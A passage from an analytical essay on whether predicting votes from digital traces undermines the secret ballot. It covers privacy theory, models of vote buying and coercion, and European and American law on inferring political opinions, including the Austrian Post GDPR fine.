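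These cases make the landlord's motive believable and show that officials will use software to look for opponents. But the employers reacted to a party named on a résumé, and the officials were reportedly searching for things people had written, so neither group needed to predict a vote. Someone who wants to punish opponents can often find clearer evidence than an estimate of how they probably voted.

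### Whether employment and tenancy law already protects voters

Mainz and colleagues discuss at length the objection that employment and tenancy laws, rather than the secret ballot, may stop bosses and landlords from punishing voters. If so, losing some secrecy matters less. They give three replies. The laws don't prevent ostracism, since no court can order the neighbors to drive Mary to Mass. Landlords and employers can get around the laws with a pretext, just as some employers fire pregnant women and give another reason. And some voters are neither employees nor tenants.

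The reply about pretexts is the most important, though it proves less than the paper suggests. A landlord has to find a pretext, which is harder when the tenant pays on time. The data company also has a record of his order and payment, and a lawyer who obtained it could show his real motive. The law therefore deters some landlords, but not all. The secret ballot, by contrast, kept the landlord from learning how his tenants voted, so nobody had to prove his motive. The reply about people who are neither employees nor tenants is weaker, because people whom nobody can fire or evict are harder to punish, although a shopkeeper can still lose customers.

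### Whether an inference can violate privacy

Mary might feel that the company wronged her before the landlord used its report. Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, argues that an inference like the company's does not by itself violate the right to privacy if the data were obtained legitimately. In his example, Jones tells his neighbor Tim about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, discovers from public data that owners of that type of truck usually vote Republican. He concludes that Jones probably does too, which Jones had wanted to hide. Jones volunteered the fact about the truck and Tim was entitled to use the public data, so Mainz thinks no step could have violated Jones's privacy rights. He compares this to Robert Nozick's theory of property, in which whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just.

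Mainz is answering Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson, who hold that people give up their privacy only over what they meant to make public. They imagine Annabel, an actress who posts her DNA online to encourage others to donate theirs, unaware that it reveals a rare disorder. In their view, a researcher who works out the disorder and tells the newspapers violates her right to privacy. They even accept that Sherlock Holmes would infringe that right by deducing her condition from her stories at a party, if he knew she wanted to keep it secret. Mainz objects that merely having a thought could then violate someone's rights, and that Tim might have to put his fingers in his ears whenever Jones mentioned the truck. He also discusses Lauritz Munch, who sees no difference in principle between learning something private with an X-ray device and learning it from statistics.

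The objection about Tim's ears works well for neighbors, who can't help noticing things, but much less well for a company that has to buy data, train a model and run it on a list of names. A rule could prohibit those actions without policing anyone's thoughts.

Mainz's principle also covers only information the company obtained legitimately. He allows that Facebook may fail this test when it infers the politics of people who never joined, using contact details taken from their friends' phones. Some of Mary's data came from firms whose terms she had accepted, quite possibly without reading them, and whether that counts as legitimate is debatable. Mainz adds that someone can use a harmless inference wrongfully. He can therefore consistently condemn Mary's eviction while denying that the guess about her vote violated her privacy.

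### What defenders of open voting would say

Some philosophers think votes should be public, in which case exposing them might be no loss. John Stuart Mill argued that a voter holds power over other people and should use it "under the eye and criticism of the public". By 1861 he thought coercion by landlords and employers was no longer the main danger in British elections. Geoffrey Brennan and Philip Pettit revived his case in 1990, arguing that people who have to show their votes will vote in ways they can defend, and that larger electorates and stronger laws had made intimidation less of a threat.

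Vandamme (2017), in *Voting Secrecy and the Right to Justification*, agrees that voters owe others reasons for their votes, but would keep the ballot secret to protect people from domination. He cites a count by Adam Przeworski in which incumbents won 92% of recorded elections with public voting and 76% of those with secret voting. Other differences between the countries and periods could explain part of that gap. Uhrenfeldt, who helped create Mary, argued in his dissertation that public voting might make voters better informed, but he did not recommend it.

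Even someone who accepts Mill's argument has little reason to welcome Mary's situation, because inference exposes her to the pressure of open voting without the discussion that was supposed to justify it. Mill wanted voters to answer to the public, but nobody asks Mary for her reasons. The landlord learns her predicted vote while his own vote stays hidden. If her neighbors had persuaded her to change her mind, a prediction based on her old posts would not have reflected the change.

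Lever (2012), in *Privacy and Democracy*, doubts that public pressure would improve voting much. She argues that shaming falls hardest on people who are unpopular, poor, shy or inarticulate, whatever they have done, and Mary's treatment fits that description. But Lever also values secrecy for a reason unrelated to intimidation, which is that it expresses the idea that citizens don't need anyone's approval in order to vote. That part of the secret ballot remains even when someone guesses a vote accurately, because the landlord can evict Mary but can't make her account for her vote before she casts the next one.

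## Whether a prediction can enforce vote buying or coercion

The landlord at St. John's Apartments punished Mary for a vote she had already cast. A vote buyer wants to change a vote before the seller casts it, but under a secret ballot she can take his money and vote as she likes. A coercer who relies on threats has the same problem. A prediction doesn't solve it, because the seller's vote has no effect on the prediction. Mainz and colleagues set vote buying aside for a slightly different reason, which is that even a very accurate prediction can't guarantee that the seller kept her word. But a buyer could accept a check that was wrong one time in ten.

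### The seller's choice

Suppose a buyer wants Nadia to vote for A, though she prefers B. He promises to pay her after the election if she passes a check. Whatever evidence he uses for the check is his monitoring signal. Let $R$ be the payment and $C$ what it costs Nadia, in dollars, to vote against her preference. If she complies, she passes with probability $p_c$ but bears the cost. If she defects, she passes with probability $p_d$ and bears no cost. Complying is worth her while only if

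$$R\,(p_c - p_d) \ge C$$

What counts is the difference that her vote makes to her chance of passing. In this invented example, $C$ is $30.

| What the buyer checks | Passes after complying | Passes after defecting | Smallest payment that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph of the marked ballot | 100% | 0% | $30 |
| A less reliable signal of the vote | 90% | 20% | $43 |
| A prediction from traces that predate the vote | 90% | 90% | None |

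A signal that depends on Nadia's actual vote can be wrong fairly often and still enforce the deal if the buyer pays a little more. But a prediction based on what she liked, posted and visited before the election can't enforce it, because her vote changes none of that. She gets the money if the model labels her a voter for A and nothing if it labels her a voter for B, however she actually voted. She therefore does better to vote for B, the candidate she prefers. This holds even if the payment is a million dollars and the model is right about 99% of people.

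The formula depends on how Nadia's own label would change if she changed her vote, and it wouldn't. The model's accuracy can't be used instead, because it compares different people. If a model labels 90% of A's voters and 10% of B's voters as supporters of A, the difference is 80 percentage points, and putting that into the formula would wrongly suggest that a payment of $37.50 is enough. Nadia's situation resembles Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor has already filled a box with money or left it empty, depending on which choice it expected a person to make. Some philosophers think the person should choose as if the choice could still affect the box, but a vote buyer would be unwise to count on sellers who reason that way.

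The same condition covers threats if $R$ is the size of the penalty and passing the check means escaping it. If losing her flat would cost Nadia $6,000, a signal that changes her chance of eviction by half a percentage point is enough to offset the $30. Coercion can therefore work with signals that are far too weak for vote buying. A prediction from old traces may give Nadia a reason to delete her posts, but it still gives her no reason to vote for A, because her vote doesn't change her chance of eviction at all.

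### Photographs, messages and phones

A photograph of a marked ballot doesn't prove how someone voted. In many places a voter can take the picture, tell the poll workers she made a mistake, and get a fresh ballot. She can also use an image model to move the mark in the photograph. If 30% of voters who broke the deal got away with one of these tricks, the buyer would have to raise his offer from $30 to $43. He could instead demand a live video from the voting booth, which is harder to fake but easier for poll workers to notice.

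American states disagree about whether to allow ballot photographs. A federal appeals court struck down New Hampshire's ban in 2016, after the state could not point to any recent vote buying that the ban would have prevented. But a ban helps a voter under pressure, because it gives her an excuse for not taking a picture.

Digital traces can also help a buyer monitor votes if voters leave them after voting and their content depends on how they voted. For example, someone who voted for B may text her sister about it that evening. Suppose that a quarter of defectors mention their real vote in a message, and that 2% of people who complied write something that looks like a confession. A buyer who could read all their messages would pass 98% of those who complied and 75% of those who defected. If $30 would be enough to make a voter comply when the buyer could see her ballot, he would have to offer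 about $130 when relying on her messages. Language models make it easy to search thousands of messages for such remarks, so the main difficulty would be getting access to them.

This signal is also fragile, because a check changes a seller's behavior only if she knows about it. If Nadia knows that the buyer will read her messages, she can say nothing, or tell her sister that she voted for A. If she doesn't know, she will write more honestly, but the check won't have influenced her vote. A secret search can help someone punish defectors, but it can't deter voters until they learn that such searches happen, and then they will be more careful about what they write.

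A demand to hand over the whole phone is harder to prepare for. Nadia can be careful about what she writes, but her sister may reply, "I'm glad B got another vote." The phone may also hold a ballot photograph or a chatbot's notes about her politics. If she refuses to hand it over, a husband or boss may treat that as a confession. The Georgia ballot records that a researcher put back in order are even more useful to a coercer, because they show the vote itself and the voter can't edit them.

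Someone who lives with the voter may not need a prediction. *The voting experience and beliefs about ballot secrecy* (Dowling, Doherty and colleagues, 2019) reports that many Americans who vote by mail fill out their ballots in front of other people. A husband who watches his wife mark her ballot and seals the envelope has a free and nearly perfect check on how she voted.

### How Argentine brokers keep track of voters

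Vote buying survived the secret ballot in many countries long before there were digital traces to study. In *Perverse Accountability*, Stokes (2005) asked how it survives under political machines, which are parties that win support by handing out goods and favors through local workers, often called brokers. One broker for Argentina's Peronist party was responsible for about 40 voters and had ten bags of food to give them.

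Stokes distinguishes a voter's type (whether she leans toward or against the party) from her action (how she voted). Brokers try to learn both. They know a neighbor's type from her job, her parents' politics and what she has said over the years. For action, one broker said that a neighbor who votes the wrong way can't look you in the eye on election day, which is a signal, even if an unreliable one. Nearly all the predictions that researchers make from digital traces are about type.

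In Stokes's model, the party gives a voter a gift worth $b$ at every election and stops forever if it catches her defecting. Brokers do seem to hold grudges. One of them said of a person she suspected, "He's dead. He died, forever." If $C$ is again the cost of voting against one's preference, the voter complies when

$$C \le \lambda b, \qquad \lambda = \frac{p\beta}{1-\beta+p\beta}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the party notices a defection, and $\beta$ is how much the voter values the next election's gift compared with this one's. If $\beta$ is 0.8 and $C$ is $30, a gift of $45 is enough when the party notices half of all defections, but the gift has to be worth $105 when the party notices one in ten. If the party notices none, it can buy votes only from people who don't care which side wins.

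Knowing a voter's type doesn't raise $p$, but it can save the party money. With the same $\beta$ and a one-in-ten chance of noticing, a voter whose cost is only $2 will comply for a gift worth $7. Stokes argues that machines should look for such mild opponents, since loyal supporters would vote for the party anyway and firm opponents would cost too much. A statistical model could give some limited help with this. It may give someone a 50% chance of supporting either party because she is indifferent or because it has almost no information about her, and the probability alone doesn't show which. Models trained on liberals and conservatives but not moderates are especially badly suited to finding indifferent voters.

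Argentine parties could also influence the vote directly because they printed their own ballots, which voters could bring from outside or pick up in the booth. A Peronist organizer described handing voters the party's ballot in the taxi and taking them straight to the line at the polls, so that nobody had time to give them a different one. A determined voter could still switch ballots in the booth. In a survey of 1,920 people, those who voted with a ballot from a party worker were more likely to have received goods from a party, as were people in smaller towns. Both results fit the idea that parties give goods where they can monitor votes, but brokers may simply hand ballots and food to the same people. Argentina moved to a single official ballot for its national elections in 2025.

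Even with these methods, the party's control seems to have been loose. Among low-income respondents, 12% said they had received goods, and about one in five of those recipients said the goods influenced their vote. People may be ashamed to admit that they took goods or that the goods influenced them. Only 7% of the whole sample said they had received anything, while 44% said that parties had handed out goods in their neighborhood.

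### Paying people to vote or to stay home

A party may not need to monitor how people vote. In *Vote Buying or Turnout Buying?*, Nichter (2008) argues that much of what looks like vote buying is payment to supporters for turning out. These supporters already prefer the party, so it only has to check that they voted. Stokes's explanation predicts that parties pay mild opponents, while Nichter's predicts that they pay strong supporters. Nichter found that Stokes's Argentine data fit his explanation better, and her results show that people who preferred the Peronists were more likely to receive goods. Stokes also acknowledges that brokers pick people who complain and ask for something, so vote buying and turnout buying probably coexist.

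Turnout is easy to check. In India, parties have posted local men who know every voter by sight at polling places. In the United States, the voter file shows who voted. If a buyer pays people to vote or stay home, the probability of passing the check is therefore close to 1 for those who comply and close to 0 for those who don't. The buyer still has to decide whom to pay, which depends on each voter's type, and that can be predicted.

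Suppose a party pays $20 to each predicted supporter who would otherwise have stayed home. The party gains a vote if the prediction is right, and the other side gains one if it is wrong. With accuracy $q$, the average gain per payment is $q - (1 - q)$, or $2q - 1$ votes. Predictions from five demographic facts are 64% accurate, so each net vote costs about $71. It costs about $42 at 74%, which a good model of someone's posts might reach, and $25 at 90%, which is realistic for people who keep liking one party's posts. Political Science Now's *Can Politicians Buy Votes?* puts door-to-door canvassing in the United States at $47 per vote in 2020 dollars. At the invented price of $20 per payment, vote buying is therefore cheaper than canvassing at the two higher accuracies but not at 64%. In practice the party would also waste money on people who were going to vote anyway.

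The same calculation, with the signs reversed, applies to the old practice of paying opponents to stay home. Guenther's paper on the decline of American turnout cites historians who found that when New York adopted the secret ballot, newspapers reported less vote buying and more payments to stay home.

Sønderholm, Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2021), in *Big Data Analytics and How to Buy an Election*, describe a modern way to buy abstention that they think is lawful. The buyer predicts who will vote for the other side and hires some of those people for a job that keeps them from voting. Prediction is well suited to choosing whom to hire, but the buyer confirms that they abstained by checking the voter file, which is a public record.

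The scheme's legality is doubtful, at least in the United States. Swann (2024), in *No, this advocacy group isn't paying people $200 to vote*, explains that federal law bans paying someone to vote, to withhold a vote, or to choose a particular candidate. The employer tries to avoid the ban by paying for work. But where people can vote early or by mail, a job on election day doesn't stop them from voting. The employer would have to make the wages depend on not voting, which the law forbids.

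Threats can work the same way. A landlord can threaten to evict any tenants he believes are opponents if they vote, then check the voter file to see whether they did. In Mary's story, the data company confirmed that she had voted before it guessed how she voted, so a tenant who knew about that step could have protected herself by staying home. The landlord can't use a prediction to force Mary to vote his way, but he can use it with the turnout record to keep her from voting.

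In one documented case, the company behind the card game Cards Against Humanity used political data to choose whom to pay. In October 2024, it offered up to $100 to Americans who had not voted in 2020. CBS News (2024) reported that they had to write an apology, make a plan to vote and post a ready-made insult about Donald Trump on social media. The company checked their details against data it had bought from a broker, and according to NBC DFW (2024) it was aiming at "blue-leaning" residents of swing states. At least 1,767 people apologized. The company could see from the posts that people had done their part, so it had no need to check their votes.

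An observer can also get people to reveal their political leanings without using a model. Before Wisconsin's 2025 Supreme Court election, Elon Musk's America PAC offered $100 to residents who signed a petition against "activist judges". Such a petition attracts mostly sympathizers, although people who just want the money can sign too.

Governments have also used digital tools to monitor turnout. In Venezuela's 2018 presidential election, Nicolás Maduro promised a prize to people who voted and scanned a state-issued identity card at the polls. The scan could show the government that a person had come to vote. The prizes reportedly never arrived. Nobody in these cases used a prediction to check how a person had voted, and nobody seems to have documented a vote buyer doing so.

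### Checking a group instead of a person

A broker who can't see individual ballots can still use election results as a signal of how people voted. *Small Aggregates, Big Manipulation* (Rueda 2017) argues that Colombian brokers make future payments depend on a polling station's published results, and that this works only at stations where few people vote.

To see why the size of a polling station matters, suppose a broker pays everyone who votes there if at least 90% of them vote for A. Nadia is one of these voters, and each of the others complies with a probability of 90%. Her vote affects whether she is paid only if the others' votes for A are exactly one short of the number required.

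| Voters at the station | Chance that one vote decides the payment | Smallest payment per voter, if C is $30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | $77 |
| 100 | 13% | $230 |
| 200 | 9% | $320 |
| 400 | 7% | $450 |

The payment is high but possible for a group of ten, while for a group of 400 it would be cheaper to find another way to win. The example also makes the broker's task easier by assuming that he has paid everybody. Most real stations include many voters he has not paid, and their votes make the total harder to interpret. But sellers may watch one another or feel guilty about costing their neighbors money, in which case a smaller payment would be enough.

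Predictions could help the broker judge from a station's published total whether the voters he paid defected, because they reduce his uncertainty about how everyone else voted. Say he has paid 40 of the station's 200 voters. If he knows nothing about the other 160 and treats each as a coin toss, their total will typically vary by about six votes, which could hide several defections. If he has a calibrated prediction for each of them that is right 90% of the time, the typical variation falls to about four. He still wouldn't know which sellers had defected, and he would probably blame those who had already looked most like opponents.

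Rueda found more vote buying in Colombian municipalities with smaller polling stations, using survey data and reports from citizens and election monitors. The evidence suggested that group monitoring explained this, rather than brokers identifying individual defectors more easily in small places. In *Political Agency, Election Quality, and Corruption*, Rueda and Ruiz used a rule that caps most Colombian polling stations at 400 registered voters. A precinct with 400 voters has one station, while a precinct with 401 has two, with about 200 voters each. They compared municipalities on either side of these thresholds and estimated that a 10% increase in reports of vote buying made authorities 4.8 percentage points more likely to prosecute the mayor for misconduct.

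Parties can use the same figures to check on their own brokers, who may keep the money or not visit anyone. Political Science Now's *How Turnout Buying Depends Upon the Party's Capacity to Monitor Brokers* reports that splitting a precinct in Mexico into more polling stations increased turnout and votes for two major parties. With the extra results, the parties could tell more precisely which brokers were getting people to the polls.

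Detailed results also make it harder to cheat in the count, which is a reason not to publish only large totals. Rueda, Grossman and Ge (2025), in *Do More Disaggregated Electoral Results Deter Aggregation Fraud?*, studied 123 low- and middle-income countries from 2000 to 2020. When a country began to publish much more detailed results, experts' ratings of irregularities such as false counting fell by about 56% of their average. The study found no sign that politicians turned to vote buying or violence instead. This conflicts with the Colombian evidence less than it seems to, because experts' ratings of whole countries could easily miss an increase in vote buying in a few small places, and many of the changes were between large units such as provinces and districts. The findings suggest that group monitoring is a local danger, which officials could reduce by merging the results of the smallest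 groups and publishing the rest in detail.

### Threats that people believe

The seller's decision depends on the probabilities she believes. If Nadia thinks her boss has a 5% chance of finding out how she voted, and losing her job would cost her $6,000, the threat carries an expected loss of $300, ten times the $30. Her belief gives the threat this force even if her boss has no way of finding out. Bluffing takes much less effort than learning enough individual votes to matter in an election, which Kiewiet de Jonge calls "an enormous undertaking" in *Beliefs about Ballot Monitoring in Latin America*.

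In a 2003 survey of 2,000 Argentines, Stokes asked whether party workers could find out how someone in the neighborhood had voted, even though the vote was secret; 37% said yes, 51% said no and the rest didn't know. A man in a small city told her that party workers would come up to people and name the candidate they had voted for. "I don't know how they do it, but they know," he said. His wife had heard at a party office that her cousin had voted for a rival candidate, and the cousin admitted it.

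The party workers may only have guessed well. An accurate prediction is most useful to a coercer when it convinces voters that their ballots aren't secret. An employer could use a model to tell each worker how they voted in the last election. If the model is right about 90% of them, most will be told correctly, and they may conclude that he can see their ballots. They would then have a reason to comply with his next threat, even though the model couldn't detect a defection.

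A bluff like this can fail. The 10% whom he labels wrongly know at once that he is guessing, and they may say so. Anyone who defects and then hears the boss thank her for her loyalty also learns that he is guessing, but she has to risk her job to find out, and she has good reason not to tell her co-workers how she knows. The bluff would probably last longest where people don't trust one another enough to share what the boss told them.

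Many Americans already doubt that their votes are secret. In a survey of about 2,900 adults in December 2010, Dowling and colleagues found that 12% said their choices were not kept secret, and 36% thought it would not be too difficult for politicians, union officials or their employers to find out whom they had voted for. The 36% is close to the Argentine figure, although the questions differed. By then the United States had used official ballots for over a century. Some people's doubts rested on mistakes. Of those who had voted in person, 6% said they had written their name on the ballot.

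Doubts about ballot secrecy may affect how people vote. Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2012) found that social pressures appeared to have more influence on the votes of people who had such doubts. This is a correlation, and these people may differ from others in many ways, but it is what one would expect if they thought others might find out how they voted.

The evidence on turnout is stronger because it comes from an experiment. For *Do Perceptions of Ballot Secrecy Influence Turnout?* (2011), Gerber, Huber and colleagues worked with Connecticut's secretary of state before the 2010 election to send randomly chosen registered voters letters explaining how the law protects ballot secrecy and forbids intimidation at the polls. Others got a letter about civic duty, a placebo letter that didn't mention secrecy, or nothing. Among people with no record of ever having voted, the secrecy letters raised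 turnout by 3.4 percentage points, an increase of about a fifth. The other letters did less. Among people who had voted before, the secrecy letters made almost no difference, perhaps because they had already seen how voting works.

The letters show that a mistaken belief about secrecy can keep people from voting, even when no one has threatened them. They did not test whether fear changes whom people vote for, since the researchers could see only who turned out. Gerber and colleagues also describe a small experiment before an Iowa caucus, a party meeting where people choose a candidate openly. Among 232 potential participants, turnout was about 22 percentage points lower for those who got a message saying that their votes would not be secret than for those whose otherwise similar message left this out. Someone who wanted opponents to stay home could try to create the same fear about an ordinary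 election by claiming that a computer can tell how everyone votes.

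## Laws on inferring political views, from Austria's postal service to American data brokers

Austrian Post, which delivers the country's mail, also sells advertisers data for targeted mailings. From 2017 it estimated how likely millions of named people were to be interested in advertising from each political party, and it sold some of the results. The regulator fined it €18 million, and a man sued it for €1,000 because it had linked him to a party he found embarrassing. Nobody in either case had lost a job or a home, but the Austrian courts decided that a guess about someone's politics deserves the same protection as the person's real views. American law leaves companies largely free to make such guesses and deals mainly with what people do with them.

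### How Austrian Post made its scores

*TE Vwgh Erkenntnis 2021/12/14 Ro 2021/04/0007* (2021), a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, describes how Austrian Post estimated people's interest in party advertising. Polling firms asked anonymous respondents about their age, education, income and home area, and whether they were interested in election advertising from the parties. Austrian Post then divided the population into marketing groups by traits like these. It used the polls and regional election results to calculate how likely each group's members were to be interested in each party's advertising. It then placed named people in the groups and gave each person their group's values. Each person received a rating of "very low", "low", "high" or "very high" for each of five parties.

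The company's ratings were an ordinary demographic forecast, a method that predicts American votes rather badly. Everyone in a group got the same ratings, whatever their own views. If 40% of a group wanted to hear from a party and the company rated the whole group "high", the rating would be wrong for the other 60%. The ratings also estimated interest in party advertising, which is less closely tied to how someone votes than party affiliation is.

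For marketing, the company also used records of how many parcels people received, and it used mail-forwarding orders to estimate how likely they were to move (2B Advice, *Data protection violations in direct marketing*, 2025). Customers had given it this information so that it could deliver their mail.

### Whether a wrong guess is sensitive data

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Article 9 prohibits companies and public bodies from processing special category data, which include data "revealing" political opinions, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Austrian Post had not asked for consent, so it needed to show that its ratings fell outside the article.

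Austrian Post first argued that its ratings weren't personal data. It said a rating described an anonymous marketing group and was at most a presumption about any one member. It added that if ratings counted as personal data, publishing election results would be illegal too, because anyone can use the results to guess how a particular person votes. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof rejected the comparison because Austrian Post's database attached a value to people's names, which an election analysis doesn't do. A rating also didn't have to be right to count as personal data, since a false statement about a person is still a statement about that person.

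The company also argued that a person's opinion can only be "revealed" by something the person has done, but these ratings came from other people's survey answers. The administrative court rejected this argument, adopting the reasoning of Austria's Supreme Court in a separate case from April 2021. Article 9 exists partly to protect people from discrimination, and people who discriminate act on what they believe about their victims, so acting on a presumed opinion can cause the same harm as acting on a real one. The administrative court added that an indirect hint is enough if an average outsider would understand it, and that a low rating also counts because rejecting a party is a political attitude.

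This reasoning fits Mary less well than Anna, the tenant whom the landlord's data company labeled wrongly. A law that protected only true information would have left Anna with no claim, even though the false label harmed her.

The Austrian Supreme Court agreed that data don't become sensitive merely because someone could draw vague conclusions about politics from them, and it did not treat the claimant's address or gender as special category data. This limit seems necessary. An address helps predict a vote, so without the limit a plumber's customer list would be special category data. But the strictest rule may then apply only when someone records a guess about a person's politics, and by that time a company may have spent years lawfully collecting the data it needs.

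The EU's Court of Justice has since moved in the same direction. In August 2022 it decided C-184/20, a case about a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. The ethics commission published the declarations online, including the name of each official's spouse or partner, and readers could usually deduce the official's sexual orientation from that name. The court held that publishing data that can indirectly reveal a sensitive fact counts as processing special category data.

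That ruling alone doesn't settle the status of a guess like Austrian Post's, because placing someone in a marketing group is often wrong, while deducing a man's orientation from his husband's name is nearly certain to be right. Two later rulings are more relevant. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the court said that the ban in Article 9 applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. In a 2024 case about online pharmacies, it treated orders for non-prescription medicines as health data about the customer, even though the customer might have been buying for somebody else. None of these cases involved scoring people's politics, but together they make the Austrian result look secure.

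### Mary in Vienna

If St. John's Apartments were in Vienna, the GDPR would bind both the data company and the landlord, who ordered the report and kept it. Calculating the 92% without Mary's explicit consent would probably be unlawful, whatever the landlord did next. This would protect her much better than a law against political evictions, under which she would have to prove that the complaint about her balcony furniture was a pretext.

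The company's best defense would be that Mary had published her views herself by posting on political forums, since Article 9 has an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public". The Court of Justice reads this exception narrowly. In the 2023 Meta case, it held that clicking a like button makes the information public in this sense only if the user has knowingly chosen settings that show it to everybody. In 2024, it held that a man who had mentioned his homosexuality at a public event had not thereby allowed Facebook to use other data about his sexual orientation for advertising. The company might therefore be able to rely on Mary's posts, but probably not on a probability calculated by combining them with data about her car and shopping. Even for the posts, it would need a lawful reason to process them, and a landlord's doubts about his tenants' devotion are a weak reason.

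Mary would still have to find out. The man who sued Austrian Post learned of his rating by asking the company what data it held about him, according to VKI (2023), an Austrian consumer association. The GDPR gives everybody this right, but Mary doesn't know that the data company exists, and a landlord who invents a breach of the lease may also lie about what is in his files. The neighbors would mostly be free to gossip, because the law doesn't cover purely personal or household activities.

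The GDPR would probably protect her mainly by making a reputable company refuse the job. This protection was stronger when only a company could infer someone's vote. A landlord can now break the same law without anyone else knowing, by pasting her posts into a language model on his own computer.

### What the guesses cost Austrian Post

The regulator opened an investigation in January 2019, after press reports, and fined the company that October. The penalty took almost seven years to become final. According to GRC Report's *Austrian High Court Upholds €13 Million GDPR Fine Over Political Profiling*, a lower court stopped the penalty proceedings, the top administrative court revived them, and in December 2024 the lower court set the fine at €16 million. In June 2026 the top court upheld the findings on the party ratings and the parcel data, but reduced the fine to €13 million and added €100,000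 in costs.

Austrian Post's own data protection staff had reviewed the ratings and wrongly concluded that they weren't personal data, so the staff never asked whether the ratings were sensitive. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *RS Vwgh 2026/6/24 Ro 2025/04/0007* (2026) still treats this as gross negligence, but counts the review in the company's favor when setting the fine.

The fine came to roughly €6 for each of the about 2.2 million people the company had rated, which may not deter a firm that expects to earn more than that from a profile. The courts had also ordered the company to stop making the ratings without consent, which probably mattered more to the people in the database than the fine did. The company deleted the ratings it didn't need for its legal defense.

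Compensation would be a stronger deterrent if everybody could claim it. A lawyer asked Austrian Post for €1,000 because it had calculated that he had a high affinity with the far-right Freedom Party. The company had not passed the rating on, because he was on a list of people who don't want advertising. He said the rating had upset him, damaged his trust and made him feel exposed. Austrian courts ordered the company to stop processing the data, but two refused him any money, and the Supreme Court asked the EU Court of Justice what the GDPR requires.

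In *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21, 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a breach of the GDPR doesn't by itself entitle anyone to compensation. A claimant must show that the breach caused them damage. But the damage can be emotional, and national courts may not reject a claim because the damage falls below some threshold of seriousness, as the Austrian courts had done. National law still determines the amount of compensation.

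If all 2.2 million people had received €1,000, the company would have owed €2.2 billion, nearly 170 times the final fine. But claimants have had little success. A regional court in Feldkirch awarded another man €800 over the same ratings (datenrecht.ch), but the appeal court in Innsbruck decided differently in February 2020 (Janisch (2023)). That was before the Court of Justice ruled out a threshold. In December 2023, in a case about hacked tax records, the Court of Justice went further and held that a well-founded fear that someone will misuse one's data can itself be damage. A voter whose rating had reached her landlord would have a much better claim than the lawyer, whose rating was never shared outside the company.

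### Faces, political advertising and a proposed reform

Europe's other rules on political inference are narrower. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that sort individuals by their biometric data, which come from processing bodily or behavioral characteristics such as a face or a voice, to infer their political opinions. The ban applies to anyone who sells such a system or uses one professionally, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For example, an employer may not run applicants' photographs through a model like the ones in the face studies. Researchers may still build such models, since the Act exempts systems made solely for scientific research.

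The ban doesn't cover text, likes, browsing records or locations, because they aren't biometric data. This leaves out the most informative traces while covering one of the least informative. The ban wouldn't have stopped Mary's landlord, whose data company didn't need to analyze her face. It might not even cover a photograph of her in a campaign T-shirt if the software inferred her views from the T-shirt.

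The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. Anyone who uses personal data to target political advertisements online may use only data they collected directly from the person, and only with that person's explicit consent to its use for political advertising. Even with consent, they may not profile people using special category data. Parties can still write to their own members and subscribers. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU rather than comply.

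Under these rules, a campaign could not use scores like Austrian Post's to target advertisements on a website. But the targeting limits cover only online advertising, so they wouldn't affect paper leaflets. They also wouldn't apply to a landlord like Mary's, who was trying to find out about her rather than persuade her.

A leaked draft of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, would have limited Article 9 to data that "directly" reveal a sensitive fact. A party rating inferred from age and address would then probably have lost its special protection, and the company could have argued that it had a legitimate business interest in making one. The Commission dropped this change from the proposal it published on 19 November 2025.

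The published version would still make two relevant changes. It would create an exception for sensitive data that remains in the material developers use to train and run AI systems, provided they take steps to avoid and remove such data. It would also treat information as personal only for a holder who has reasonable means of identifying the person. A broker could then argue that location records labeled with codes instead of names aren't personal data when it holds them, although others have matched such codes to names. European privacy regulators objected to the second change. Both changes need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, which they don't appear to have received yet.

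### Why American party scores are mostly lawful

The American data firm TargetSmart has given party scores to over a hundred times as many people as Austrian Post rated. It advertises the scores, and no federal law forbids them.

American data brokers can infer people's political views partly because much of the raw material is public. States publish their voter files so that parties can contact voters and outsiders can check the rolls. The United States also has no general federal privacy law, so a company may usually collect and analyse personal data unless a specific rule prevents it. The First Amendment makes new rules harder to write. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing, and treated the sale and use of such data as speech. Courts would probably be at least as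 suspicious of a ban on party scores, because the scores help campaigns reach voters.

States limit what people may do with a voter file. California allows its file to be used for elections, politics, research, journalism and government, but not for commercial purposes. A company that used the file to screen tenants would break that rule. In Mary's case, though, the company used the file only to confirm that she had voted, and could have sold the landlord a report on her opinions without it.

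About twenty states have passed general privacy laws, which typically bind businesses that handle the data of tens of thousands of people or more. Most require consent before a business processes sensitive data, which generally includes religion, health, sexual orientation and precise location but, unlike in European law, not political opinions. California comes closest, because its list includes "religious or philosophical beliefs" and union membership, and a lawyer could try to argue that a political philosophy counts as a philosophical belief. Even if that argument succeeded, California residents would have to tell a business to limit its use of the data, whereas Article 9 forbids the use by default.

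These laws also exempt most information that is already public, and many exempt nonprofits, which covers most campaigns. The landlord would usually be too small for the laws to apply. The data company might be large enough, but Mary's forum posts are public, and the laws would probably not treat her support for same-sex marriage as sensitive.

A right to see one's data would help her more. Under California law, an inference about someone is personal information if a business uses it to build a profile of them. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can ask to see such inferences, even those drawn from public records. If Mary had lived in California, she could have demanded to see her 92% score, provided she knew which business to ask. Since August 2026, data brokers registered with the state have also had to act on deletion requests that residents send to all of them through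 a single website. Such a request would remove some of the purchased data about Mary, but not the voter file or her posts.

### Location data and the Federal Trade Commission

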